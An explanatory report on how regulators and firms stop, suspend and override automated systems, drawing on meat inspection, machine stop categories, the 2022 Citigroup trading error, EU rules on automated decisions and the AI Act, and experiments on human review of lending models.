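### Stopping a meat line, a food plant or a machine

The eCFR's *Rules of Practice* (1999), part 500 of the meat inspection rules, lets government inspectors from FSIS slow or stop the line in an American slaughterhouse because of insanitary conditions, unsafe or mislabelled product, or inhumane treatment of animals. They must immediately tell the plant what they have done and why, and may do so orally. Once the line has stopped, the plant can appeal, first to the inspector's supervisor.

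FSIS can also act when conditions prevent it from determining that a product is sound, without having to prove that the product is bad. The same principle would let a bank supervisor suspend a credit model because the bank had kept no usable logs, even if nobody had shown that any refusal was wrong. An equivalent of the power to slow a line would also be useful. A lender unsure about a new version of its model could cap its daily refusals at the number its staff can review.

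For most other food, the FDA can suspend a plant's registration if its food has a reasonable probability of causing serious illness or death. Nobody may then sell food from that plant in the United States. A suspension is quick because the FDA does not have to work out which products are affected, but the plant also loses sales of products that were never in doubt. The plant can have a hearing within two business days. The FDA first used this power in November 2012, against Sunland, a peanut butter maker in New Mexico, after a salmonella outbreak. FSIS can take a milder approach with meat plants by holding a suspension in abeyance and letting the plant run under agreed conditions.

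Machine designers have thought hardest about how to stop. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories.

| Category | How the machine stops | A typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off immediately | A small conveyor that halts almost at once |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, and the power then goes off | A robot arm that would drop its load without power |
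| 2 | The machine brakes under power, and the power stays on | A robot that holds its position between tasks |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power might move again. The designer must choose the less dangerous of the two. Under ISO 13850, the companion standard on emergency stops, the button is a backup and does not replace guards. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. Someone must restart it in a separate step, much as RTS 6 requires a designated employee to re-enable a trading system.

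Software can stop in similar ways. If the bank cuts off the scoring program in the middle of an application, the applicant may end up with a recorded refusal but no letter, or a letter but no record of the refusal. In a controlled stop, the program would finish the applications in progress or return them to the queue before shutting down.

### Stopping a model that belongs to somebody else

Trading firms often rent their algorithms, and the vendor may run them. ESMA's supervisory briefing of February 2026 expects the contract to give the firm an "unconditional capacity to monitor, suspend, or terminate" the trading without the vendor's consent or help. Similarly, an American broker may use a vendor's risk-control tools to comply with the Market Access Rule, but must keep direct and exclusive control of them. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, criticises firms in its *Market Access Rule*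 for using vendors' controls that they do not understand, and for letting a trading platform set their financial limits.

That briefing does not cover hospitals or ordinary lenders, but the AI Act will require deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A lender could not reliably meet that duty if its contract let the vendor delay a suspension.

Suppose a hospital rents the stroke model from the earlier example, and every scan goes to the vendor's server first and reaches the radiologists' worklist only after the model has processed it. Switching off the model would then also cut off the scans. Besides a contract clause, the hospital would need a second route that sends scans directly to the worklist, and someone on the night shift with the authority to use it. A lender would similarly need a way to send applications directly to whoever or whatever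 will decide in the model's place.

A vendor's model can also stop when the customer wants it to continue, for example if the vendor goes bankrupt, retires the version or suffers a power cut. RTS 6 requires trading firms to plan for the loss of an external supplier. A hospital has the same reason to plan, and its plan would be much the same whether the hospital or the vendor had switched off the model.

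### When stopping does harm

Article 14 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, and some systems have no obvious one.

An insulin pump is hard to shut down safely because both running and stopping can kill the patient. Too much insulin can leave the patient unconscious. But pumps use fast-acting insulin, which wears off in a few hours, and someone with type 1 diabetes who gets none can then develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The right response depends on which part has failed. If the pump loses the signal from the glucose sensor, its dosing algorithm can stop while the pump continues at a fixed background rate that the patient and doctor chose beforehand. If the pump mechanism is delivering too much insulin, it has to stop completely,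 and the patient needs an insulin pen and must know what dose to inject. Some pumps that suspend insulin when glucose is low restart after two hours if the patient does not respond, since the patient may be asleep.

When a line that fills sterile vials stops, open vials remain under the needles. The filtered air that keeps microbes away from them must keep flowing, so a sensible emergency design stops the conveyor and leaves the ventilation on. Staff discard the exposed vials, and the firm may have to discard the rest of the batch if the stop lasts longer than it has shown to be safe. The loss is usually only financial, but patients can miss treatment if the drug is scarce. Manufacturers prepare for stops with trial runs in which they fill vials with nutrient broth instead of the drug, stop the line on purpose, and check for microbial growth.

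A lender may seem to have an easier choice, because nobody is injured when it stops scoring. But suppose the lender that receives 2,000 applications a day has let most of its loan officers go. Ten remain, and each can decide 12 applications a day. These are its options, again with invented figures:

| What the lender does | Applications decided per day | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the faulty version running | 2,000 | 30 people a day wrongly refused |
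| Stop all scoring and decide by hand | 120 | 1,880 people a day join a queue |
| Send only the 80 blank-field applications to loan officers | 2,000 | Possible only once the lender knows the cause |
| Return to the previous version | 2,000 | May fail if other things have changed since |

American law gives a lender 30 days to answer a completed application. Ten loan officers can clear about 2,500 applications in that time, but the queue would pass that number on the second day.

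The choice can be written as a simple inequality. Let *r* be the harm per day if the faulty system keeps running, *f* the harm per day under whatever replaces it, *T* the number of days until the repair, and *c* the one-off cost of stopping and restarting. Stopping is worthwhile if

(*r* − *f*) × *T* > *c*.

If deciding by hand is the only alternative, *f* is 1,880 delayed applicants a day and *r* is 30 wrong refusals. Unless one wrong refusal is worse than about 63 delays, *r* − *f* is negative, no value of *T* makes stopping worthwhile, and the managers would be right to keep running a system they know is faulty. If the lender can return to a previous version that works, *f* is close to zero and stopping becomes worthwhile almost immediately. A lender therefore needs a fallback before it can sensibly use its power to stop.

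The fallback also has to work, and nobody knows the true value of *f* until they have tried the fallback. Knight's staff in effect returned seven servers to an earlier version, which was dangerous because the flag's meaning had changed. A bank could easily make the same mistake if, on the same Monday, it changed its application form so that the employer code for "retired" now meant "left blank". The previous version would then treat every applicant who left the field blank as a pensioner. The bank could find this problem in an afternoon by running the old version on a week of current applications, but it has to do so before an emergency.

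A good rehearsal includes people as well as software. RTS 6 requires trading firms to test periodically whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. A hospital could call at three in the morning to check that it can reach the person authorised to switch off the stroke model. ESMA also counts a change to a kill switch's logic as a material change and recommends that firms consider retesting after such a change. Annual testing is too infrequent for a lender that retrains its model every week or changes its form every few months. Such a lender should test the fallback whenever it changes the data that the model receives.

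Rehearsals take staff time and can go wrong. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test using test data. It did not check afterwards that everything had switched back. One trading desk was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

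## Human override: who may reverse a machine, and when it helps

By Wednesday the bank in the invented case has stopped the faulty version, but the plumber still has no loan until somebody with the authority reverses the refusal. A loan officer who reverses it is checking the software's work. This is very different from setting aside a safeguard, as when a trader dismisses a warning that her order is too large and so bypasses a check on her own work. If a firm makes both kinds of override quick and easy, loan officers can correct mistakes more easily, but traders are also more easily able to place an oversized order in error.

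Some limits are hard to classify. Suppose a bank's software rejects every applicant whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, and an officer approves someone at 41%. She may be correcting a crude rule, or evading a limit that exists to stop officers from lending to their friends. The bank has to decide what the rule is for before it chooses who may override it.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On a British bank holiday in 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade, but created orders to sell $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British firms behave in markets, investigated, as did the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises their financial soundness. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give nearly the same account.

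The order system had separate fields for a dollar amount and a number of index units. Meaning to enter dollars, the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit cost about $7,700, so the order was about 7,700 times too large. The trader then checked only one field, which normally showed the order's value. A price feed was down that morning and the system had substituted −1 for the missing price, so the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

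Next, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader would have had to go through 40 screens to read them all. The warning about the order's total value was at the bottom, and it contained no figure because of the missing price. The trader could cancel everything or click "Override soft warnings", and chose to override. Another pop-up showed what was left of the order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

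Hard blocks, which the trader could not override, stopped 58 of the 349 orders and reduced the total from $444 billion to $196 billion. The FCA's notice refers to two hard blocks because it counts the limits, one on the value of each order ($2 billion) and one on the number of shares (200 million). The PRA's notice refers to 65 because it counts the alerts that those limits produced in the list of 711. If seven orders broke both limits and produced two alerts each, that would explain why there were 65 alerts for only 58 stopped orders.

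An algorithm then began to sell the remaining shares in small portions over the day. Automatic controls suspended most of the orders, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes, while an index of European shares fell by just over 4%. The team watching the orders was covering for colleagues on leave. It received 284 alerts about the orders and escalated none, while its members phoned other desks and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling. The trader who had clicked past the warnings was the first to recognise the error, noticing at 9:07 that the desk's position was badly wrong and cancelling the orders at 9:10.

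Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

The software had detected the error hundreds of times, and one more warning would have made no difference. The FCA criticised the design of the pop-up, but its main complaint was that Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket of orders. The New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. London introduced the same limit 11 days later.

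### Limits that a trader cannot click away

ESMA's 2026 briefing on algorithmic trading defines both kinds of block. A hard block stops any order that exceeds a set price, value or volume, and also limits how many messages a system sends and how often a strategy repeats. Traders may not override it, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the limit. Any change to the limit should involve the risk and compliance departments. A limit that the trading desk can set aside is not a hard block, even if the firm calls it one. Traders also should not be able to avoid a hard block by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.

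A soft block uses the same measures with lower thresholds. It warns the trader before the order goes out but lets the trader proceed. Trading firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones as well. It also recommends that dismissing a soft block take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. Re-entering them would have given Citigroup's trader a second chance to notice the wrong field, though the trader could have misread the form again.

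Staff can also defeat a limit by changing its value. One of Citigroup's controls suspended sales of a share when its price had moved 5% since the order began. Staff raised this to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident more than two years later. The FCA found that the control would have suspended more orders at 5%. The PRA also found that Citigroup's equity derivatives traders had changed a limit on order size 985 times in about a year without the approval they needed. None of these changes would appear in a count of dismissed warnings, and a firm can find them only if its audit trail records changes to its settings.

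Banks could use hard blocks on their own models. For example, an alarm on refusals among applicants who leave a field blank could also hold those refusals until someone has looked at them. In European drug manufacturing, this job belongs to a named expert, the Qualified Person, who must certify each batch before it goes on sale.

### When a signature makes a decision human

Firms often put a person at the end of an automated process and describe the result as a human decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person put their case to a human and contest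 the decision. But if a loan officer has clicked "accepted" on the automated refusal of a plumber's loan application, the bank can argue that the decision was not solely automated and that she has none of these rights.

The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. As MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains, the Court held that a score can be an automated decision if it plays a determining role in what the lender does. The Court was worried that applicants would otherwise lack protection, because a lender usually cannot explain a score it did not calculate, and the agency, which could explain it, would have owed the applicant nothing under Article 22. The German court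 had to establish how far the lender had relied on the score.

ESMA takes a stricter view of trading. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm determines individual parameters of an order, such as its price, quantity or timing, with limited or no human intervention. ESMA says a firm still meets this definition when a trader authorises every order, because an algorithm set the parameters. The firm is outside the rules only if people determine all the parameters, for example when software points out an opportunity and a trader decides what to buy, when and at what price.

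Under both tests, a human's final click does not settle whether a decision is automated, but the tests can lead to different results. If loan officers depart from the score in a third of cases, the lender can reasonably argue that the score does not determine the outcome. Under ESMA's test, a trader who rejects a third of an algorithm's orders is still engaged in algorithmic trading. ESMA's test is also easier to apply, because an inspector can see from the system's design what sets the price, whereas the SCHUFA test requires evidence about how people behave. A firm that ESMA counts as an algorithmic trader has to install controls, while a lender covered by Article 22 may not make the decision that way unless an exception applies.

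The override rate alone is poor evidence of how people behave. Officers who agree with 99% of a model's refusals may be approving them without checking, or the model may be excellent. The time they have for each decision is better evidence. The ten loan officers in the shutdown example need 40 minutes to decide an application by hand, but they would have only 2.4 minutes for each if they had to sign off all 2,000 of the day's results.

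Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025, in a package separate from the AI Act amendments, the Commission proposed rewriting it to set out when firms may take automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In April 2026 a compromise text from the presidency of the Council, which represents national governments, restored the prohibition. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the text would still make the contract exception easier to use, because a firm could rely on it even if a person could have made the decision. That would help lenders a lot, since a person can nearly always decide a loan application.

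National governments agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament should have its own by February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and the two sides can negotiate only after that. The existing Article 22 applies until they finish.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14, one of the postponed duties for high-risk systems, will require providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system, and its design must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with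 the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act goes further for remote face recognition, where it generally forbids anyone to act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. For other systems, Article 14 does not require anyone to review each output and sets no target for the share of errors a reviewer should catch. A bank might comply by giving a well-trained officer the power to override the system, even if she never uses it. The article also covers only overrides of the system's output, and does not limit which safeguards the overseer may set aside.

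### When overrides reduce errors

Take a system that makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share *e* of them wrong. A reviewer catches a share *h* of the errors, but also reverses a share *f* of the correct outputs. After her review, the error rate is

*e* × (1 − *h*) + *f* × (1 − *e*).

This is lower than *e* only if

*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

Suppose a lender's model decides 2,000 applications a day and gets 5% wrong, or 100 wrong decisions and 1,900 right ones. A reviewer who catches half the errors corrects 50. If she also reverses 3% of the correct decisions, she adds 57 errors, and the lender ends the day with 107 instead of 100. To reduce the total, she has to reverse fewer than 2.6% of the correct decisions.

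| Error rate of the machine (*e*) | Overrides help only if *f* is below (with *h* = 0.5) | How many times likelier she must be to reverse a wrong output than a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | 4 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 19 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 99 |

The last column holds for any value of *h*. It shows that overriding gets harder as machines improve, because with a very accurate system almost every output that looks wrong to the reviewer is right. As a rule of thumb, the condition is that more than half of all overrides must be correct. A firm can check this only if it later learns whether they were. When loan officers approve applicants against the model's advice, the lender can see whether those applicants repay, but it never learns whether the applicants the officers refused would have repaid.

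So far both mistakes have counted the same. If leaving an error in place costs *L* and spoiling a correct output costs *K*, overrides help when

*h* × *e* × *L* > *f* × (1 − *e*) × *K*.

Suppose a radiologist reviews brain scans that stroke-detection software has cleared, and 1% of them show a stroke. If missing a stroke is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary second look, and she catches half the missed strokes, she can call back up to half of the healthy patients for a second look and still do more good than harm.

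For a lender, by contrast, wrongly reversing a refusal costs more than letting a wrong refusal stand. Suppose a wrong refusal loses the lender €300 in profit, while a loan to someone who will not repay loses it €5,000. If 5% of refusals are wrong and the reviewer catches half of those, the lender benefits only if she reverses fewer than 0.16% of the correct refusals. But a wrongly refused applicant may also pay €1,000 more for a loan elsewhere, and counting that loss raises the limit to about 0.7%. A reviewer who reverses 0.4% of correct refusals therefore loses the lender money but produces a net gain for the lender and its customers combined, so they can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether her reviews help.

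### Can reviewers tell which outputs are wrong?

Ben Green argues that most rules on human oversight wrongly assume that people can judge the quality of an algorithm's outputs. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others ask for "meaningful" human involvement. The research Green reviews suggests that people both follow wrong advice (*h* is too low) and override good advice (*f* is too high).

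Later evidence mostly supports him. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. The inequality predicts roughly this pattern, because a person who knows less than the machine will usually spoil more outputs than she corrects.

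In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with the help of AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not remove the discrimination. The fair system did make their choices less biased by gender, though their own prejudices still had an effect. In this experiment, correcting the software did more to reduce bias than human oversight did. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override.

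Green also argues that oversight rules cause harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe and letting an agency adopt a system it would otherwise have had to justify. This is harder to test, since nobody knows what the agency would have done without the rule. His remedy, which does not depend on that claim, is for agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review.

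### Does attention last when the machine is usually right?

Even a capable reviewer may stop checking as software improves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a mathematical model in which checking takes effort and people check only when the risk of a mistake seems to justify it. As a simplified example, suppose a reviewer checks only when she thinks the chance of error is above 10%, and always finds the truth when she checks. If the software is wrong 15% of the time, she checks every decision and corrects every error. If the developers reduce the error rate to 8%, she checks nothing, and 8% of the final decisions are wrong, compared with none when the software was less accurate.

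Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 job applications and judged whether each candidate was good enough at mathematics to interview. He had built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international skills test, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without software or with software that was right about 75%, 85% or practically 100% of the time, and told those with software how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice. The results below cover the other 32, leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, and adjust for differences between the groups.

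| Software | Right answers, software alone | Right answers, recruiters | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Better | 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Near-perfect | about 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua's "Falling Asleep at the Wheel" provides only thin evidence for its headline finding that recruiters with weaker software made better decisions than those with better software. The gap is one percentage point, which chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.5). It is borderline significant (p between 0.05 and 0.06) on a ten-point scale that also accounts for how confident the recruiters were. The difference in time is much clearer, but it does not quite fit the paper's title. Recruiters with the better software spent about as long on each application as those with none, while the weaker software made recruiters spend longer.

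Recruiters who had the 85% accurate software were more than ten points less accurate than the software alone. They followed its advice about 74% of the time. We can estimate from that rate and their accuracy that they corrected roughly half of its errors and reversed about a fifth of its correct recommendations. With *e* at 15% and *h* at 0.5, overrides help only if *f* is below 8.8%, so these overrides did a lot of harm. But the recruiters had only a short file with the same kind of information the software had, whereas an official who can phone the applicant may learn something that isn't in the software's data.

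Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If reviewing software is similar, *h* falls as the machine improves, and the limits in the earlier table are too generous for the most accurate systems.

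### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who cannot prevent errors may still be useful to a firm as someone to blame for them. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, Elish argues, the human operator nearest an automated system takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on how the automation had confused them.

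A death in Arizona in 2018 fits her argument well. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was crossing the road. Uber had switched off the car's own emergency braking while its computer was driving, and relied on a safety driver to step in. The driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was plainly at fault, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, spending hours watching a machine that rarely required intervention.

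In Citigroup's case, by contrast, both regulators fined the firm rather than the trader who typed the wrong number and dismissed the warnings, although the PRA described the trader's mistake as the immediate cause. They fined the firm because British rules require trading firms to have controls that stop erroneous orders. Who takes the blame therefore depends a good deal on whom the law makes responsible for the controls. The AI Act makes the deployer responsible for arranging competent oversight, which is a reasonable start, but it does not stop a bank from disciplining an officer who had 2.4 minutes to find the mistake.

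### Reasons to keep a person anyway

Many people defend human review on grounds other than error rates. In *The right to a human in the loop*, Jones (2017) connects the European rules to human dignity, because leaving a judgment about someone entirely to a machine treats her as an object. On this view, the bank owes the plumber consideration by a person even if loan officers make as many mistakes as the model.

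No experiment on accuracy can refute that argument. But in the example above, review raised the number of wrong decisions from 100 a day to 107, so seven more applicants a day would be treated wrongly for the sake of everyone's dignity. The argument also does not justify a hurried sign-off. An officer who confirms a refusal without reading the file has not considered the applicant, and the bank misleads the applicant if it says that somebody did.

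The right to contest a decision has a stronger case, which Kaminski and Urban make at length in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). Review is also more likely to help when it is limited to contested decisions, because people who complain are more likely than others to have been wronged. Suppose the lender's model refuses 810 applicants in a day, 30 of them wrongly. A reviewer who goes through all the refusals and catches half the errors must keep *f* below 1.9%. Now suppose that 60 of the applicants complain, including 15 of the 30. A quarter of the contested refusals are wrong, so if she still catches half the errors, *f* can be as high as 16.7%. She should also catch more of them, because complainants can supply information the model lacked, such as that they are self-employed. The 15 wrongly refused applicants who don't complain get nothing, and they may well be the ones with the least time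 or confidence to do so.

### Designing a review that works

A lender can raise the share of errors among the cases it reviews, without waiting for complaints, by reviewing the applications closest to the threshold. If 60 of its model's 100 daily errors fall among the closest 200 applications, then 30% of those decisions are wrong, and a reviewer who catches half the errors helps as long as *f* is below 21%. Among the other 1,800 applications, *f* would have to be below about 1.1%, so the lender may do better not to review them. However, a fault like the one that hit the plumber can put an applicant too far from the threshold to be reviewed. The lender would need complaints or an alarm on refusals by group to find that applicant.

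The lender could also have officers decide before they see the score, and could closely review the cases where their decisions differ from the model's. This prevents officers from simply adopting the model's answer, but each case takes the full 40 minutes, so the lender could do this only for a sample.

Whichever design it picks, the lender can measure *h* and *f* by slipping in test cases. In airport security, X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into the images of real bags, and supervisors see how many the screeners catch. A lender could similarly mix old applications with known right answers into the queue, giving some of them a deliberately wrong score. The test cases would make errors more common, which might keep officers more alert, so the results might overstate how well officers would perform if the lender later stopped the tests.

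Such tests would also provide the evidence Green demands, at least for mediocre models. With a model that is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 correct test cases are enough to distinguish an officer who reverses 1% of them from one who reverses 5%. With a model that is wrong 1% of the time, the limit is 0.5%. An officer at that limit would reverse about five of the 1,000 cases, but chance could easily make it two or nine. The lender would need many thousands of test cases for each officer, which a small lender would never collect.

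## Overrides in lending: the experiments and the law

A lender can judge some overrides without planting test cases, because it can see whether the borrowers it approves repay. American bank supervisors developed a method for using this evidence. The fullest account is in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC withdrew the guidance in April 2026, but the method still works.

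### How lenders count overrides

A lender sets a cut-off score, approves applicants who reach it and refuses the rest. An officer makes a low-side override by approving someone below the cut-off, and a high-side override by refusing someone who reached it. The OCC recommended calculating each override rate as a share of the applicants on that side of the cut-off. Suppose a lender has 2,000 applicants, of whom 780 score below the cut-off and 1,220 reach it. If officers approve 39 of the 780 and refuse 61 of the 1,220, both override rates are 5%. Dividing the 39 approvals by all 2,000 applicants would give a low-side rate of just under 2%.

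Some lenders send every application within a band around the cut-off score to an officer. Banks commonly left this band out of their override counts, which the OCC considered inappropriate. If 200 applications fall within the band and officers approve 100, such a bank reports none of those decisions as overrides, although its officers have the most influence there. The OCC wanted banks to treat the top of the band as the cut-off, so that all 100 approvals would count as low-side overrides.

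The officer also has to record why she departed from the score. The OCC distinguished policy overrides, where the bank has a special rule for certain applications, from informational ones, where the officer has information that isn't in the model, such as the applicant's large deposits at the bank. It called the rest intuitive, meaning based on "gut feeling". It told banks to track how each kind performed and to phase out overrides they could not show to be effective.

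Reason codes can also reveal a fault in the model. If 40 overrides in a week have the code "self-employed, employer field blank", the model probably mishandles blanks, and the bank should fix the model instead of relying on officers to catch each case.

Supervisors worried about lenders that override credit scores too often. *Scoring and Modeling* (FDIC, 2024), a chapter written in 2007 for Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation examiners, compares a high volume of overrides to having no cut-off score at all. It accepts a temporary rise in overrides while staff learn to trust a new system.

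### Did the overrides pay off?

Suppose loans of a given size and price break even when 6% of borrowers default, and the lender has set its cut-off there. Over a year, officers approve 500 applicants below the cut-off, for whom the model predicts a 12% default rate. If 60 of them default, the officers did no better than if they had picked applicants at random. If 45 default, or 9%, the officers probably had information that the model lacked, but the lender still lost money on the loans. The overrides make money only if fewer than 30 default.

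A lender that compares the performance of overridden loans only with the model's predictions would therefore keep some overrides that lose money. A lender that looks only at profit might dismiss officers whose knowledge could improve the model.

The OCC noted that the quality of approved borrowers may take 18 to 24 months to become apparent. A lender that retrains its model every week will have replaced the model about 80 to 100 times by then, so it needs a record of which version each officer overrode.

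When a loan officer refuses an applicant the model would approve, known as a high-side override, there are no repayments to show whether the refusal was right. Lenders rarely approve applicants at random to learn from the results. The FDIC chapter warns that lending to applicants a bank would otherwise reject is too expensive. That objection is weaker for high-side overrides, because the model predicts that these applicants will be profitable. A lender could therefore approve a random tenth of them and see how many repay.

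### When officers know more than the model

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested what happens when lenders have more freedom to depart from a score. Their 428 lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later (trade credit). All subscribed to Credit2B, whose neural network scored customers from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit limit for each. In November 2018 the researchers gave a random half of the lenders a slider for raising or lowering the limit, and told them to use it to add their expertise and private information. The other lenders saw no change. The data covered nearly 500,000 customers from October 2018 to February 2019.

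Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the other lenders did. They did not lend more overall, and they made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases. Their customers' later payment records and credit scores improved more than those of the other lenders' customers.

The improvement was limited to customers that were private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For listed companies and private firms on social media, the two groups did about equally well. The model apparently already had enough information about those firms that a supplier could add little.

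Lenders without the slider could also depart from the model to some extent, so the study compares more freedom with less. It followed loans for only three months after the change. Trade credit usually carries no interest and is closely tied to sales. One of the researchers also sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

The slider would have made overrides hard to audit. Many lenders had to put Credit2B's report in the file before approving credit, and moving the slider changed the figure in the report. Credit2B did not save the adjustments, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent. An auditor could find a report in the file that matched the loan, with no sign that anyone had overridden the model.

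### When officers have other goals

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) compared an algorithm with human underwriters in a randomised car-lending experiment. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did much worse on riskier and more complex ones, while the algorithm's performance stayed fairly steady.

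Part of the gap came from incentives. Several lenders may bid for the same car buyer, and underwriters who want to win have a reason to set the price too low. The gap was wider at the points where such conflicts of interest were most likely. The experiment shows that this algorithm was better than these underwriters, but not what would have happened if they had reviewed its decisions.

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied that arrangement at a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. The company used loan officers until 2020 and then only an AI model. It brought officers back in mid-2023, after regulators capped its interest rates and it began to seek a wider range of customers. The model now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then talks online with the applicant for about half an hour,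 makes the final decision and must record the reasons.

The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers lent more, for longer and at lower rates than the model recommended.

| Average per loan | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | CNY 126,947 | CNY 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
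| Profit | CNY 12,109 (estimated) | CNY 13,153 |

The officers appear to have raised profit by about 1,000 yuan per loan, or nearly 9%, though they reduced it on about 43% of the loans. But they also committed 27% more money, and for a longer period, so profit per 100 yuan of credit limit fell from about 9.5 yuan to 8.1. The larger loans were worth making if the company can borrow as much as it likes at the interbank rate, which the calculation uses as the cost of money. If its funds are limited, it might have done better to spread the extra money over more borrowers on the model's terms.

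The researchers had to estimate the model's profit, because the loans were made on the officers' terms. They assumed that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the model's terms. This could understate the model's profit, because its smaller loans would be easier to repay, or overstate it, because its higher interest rates would make repayment harder. The company also lost principal on so few loans that the study could not test whether officers prevent defaults.

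The variation between loans is more informative than the average. When officers' notes mentioned information such as the applicant's business prospects or family support, the loans earned extra profit of about 0.2 to 0.5% of the loan. Conflicts of interest, such as when the applicant came from the officer's home town or the officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues and needed to catch up, were associated with losses of about 0.6 to 1%. Signs of tiredness or distrust of the model, such as asking again for figures the model had already processed, were associated with losses of 0.2 to 1.5%. These are correlations, but the company assigned applications to officers at random, which makes it less likely that some officers got easier cases.

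In July 2024 the company began explicitly judging its officers on how their loans performed, as well as on how many they approved. Afterwards, the officers' notes on applicants were associated with larger gains and their conflicts of interest with smaller losses, but the losses linked to tiredness and distrust grew. The new incentives did not make tired officers more careful, and may have made them more eager to prove the model wrong.

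Suppliers in the Credit2B experiment also had their own goals. When they competed with other suppliers for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but won more orders. A model trained only to predict late payment would measure only the first result. A supplier might reasonably accept the trade-off, but a bank that sells only loans has less reason to.

### What the lender shows its officers

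*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The reviewers had either limited or rich information, and they either saw the algorithm's reasons or did not. People and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone, by an amount that varied with the information shown.

In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains that the study varied whether reviewers saw the algorithm's main reasons. Seeing them did not make reviewers disagree much more often, but it helped them choose better when to disagree. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Press accounts nevertheless present the study as a lesson in scepticism, and the same article reports that loan officers decided better when the researchers encouraged them to evaluate recommendations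 critically.

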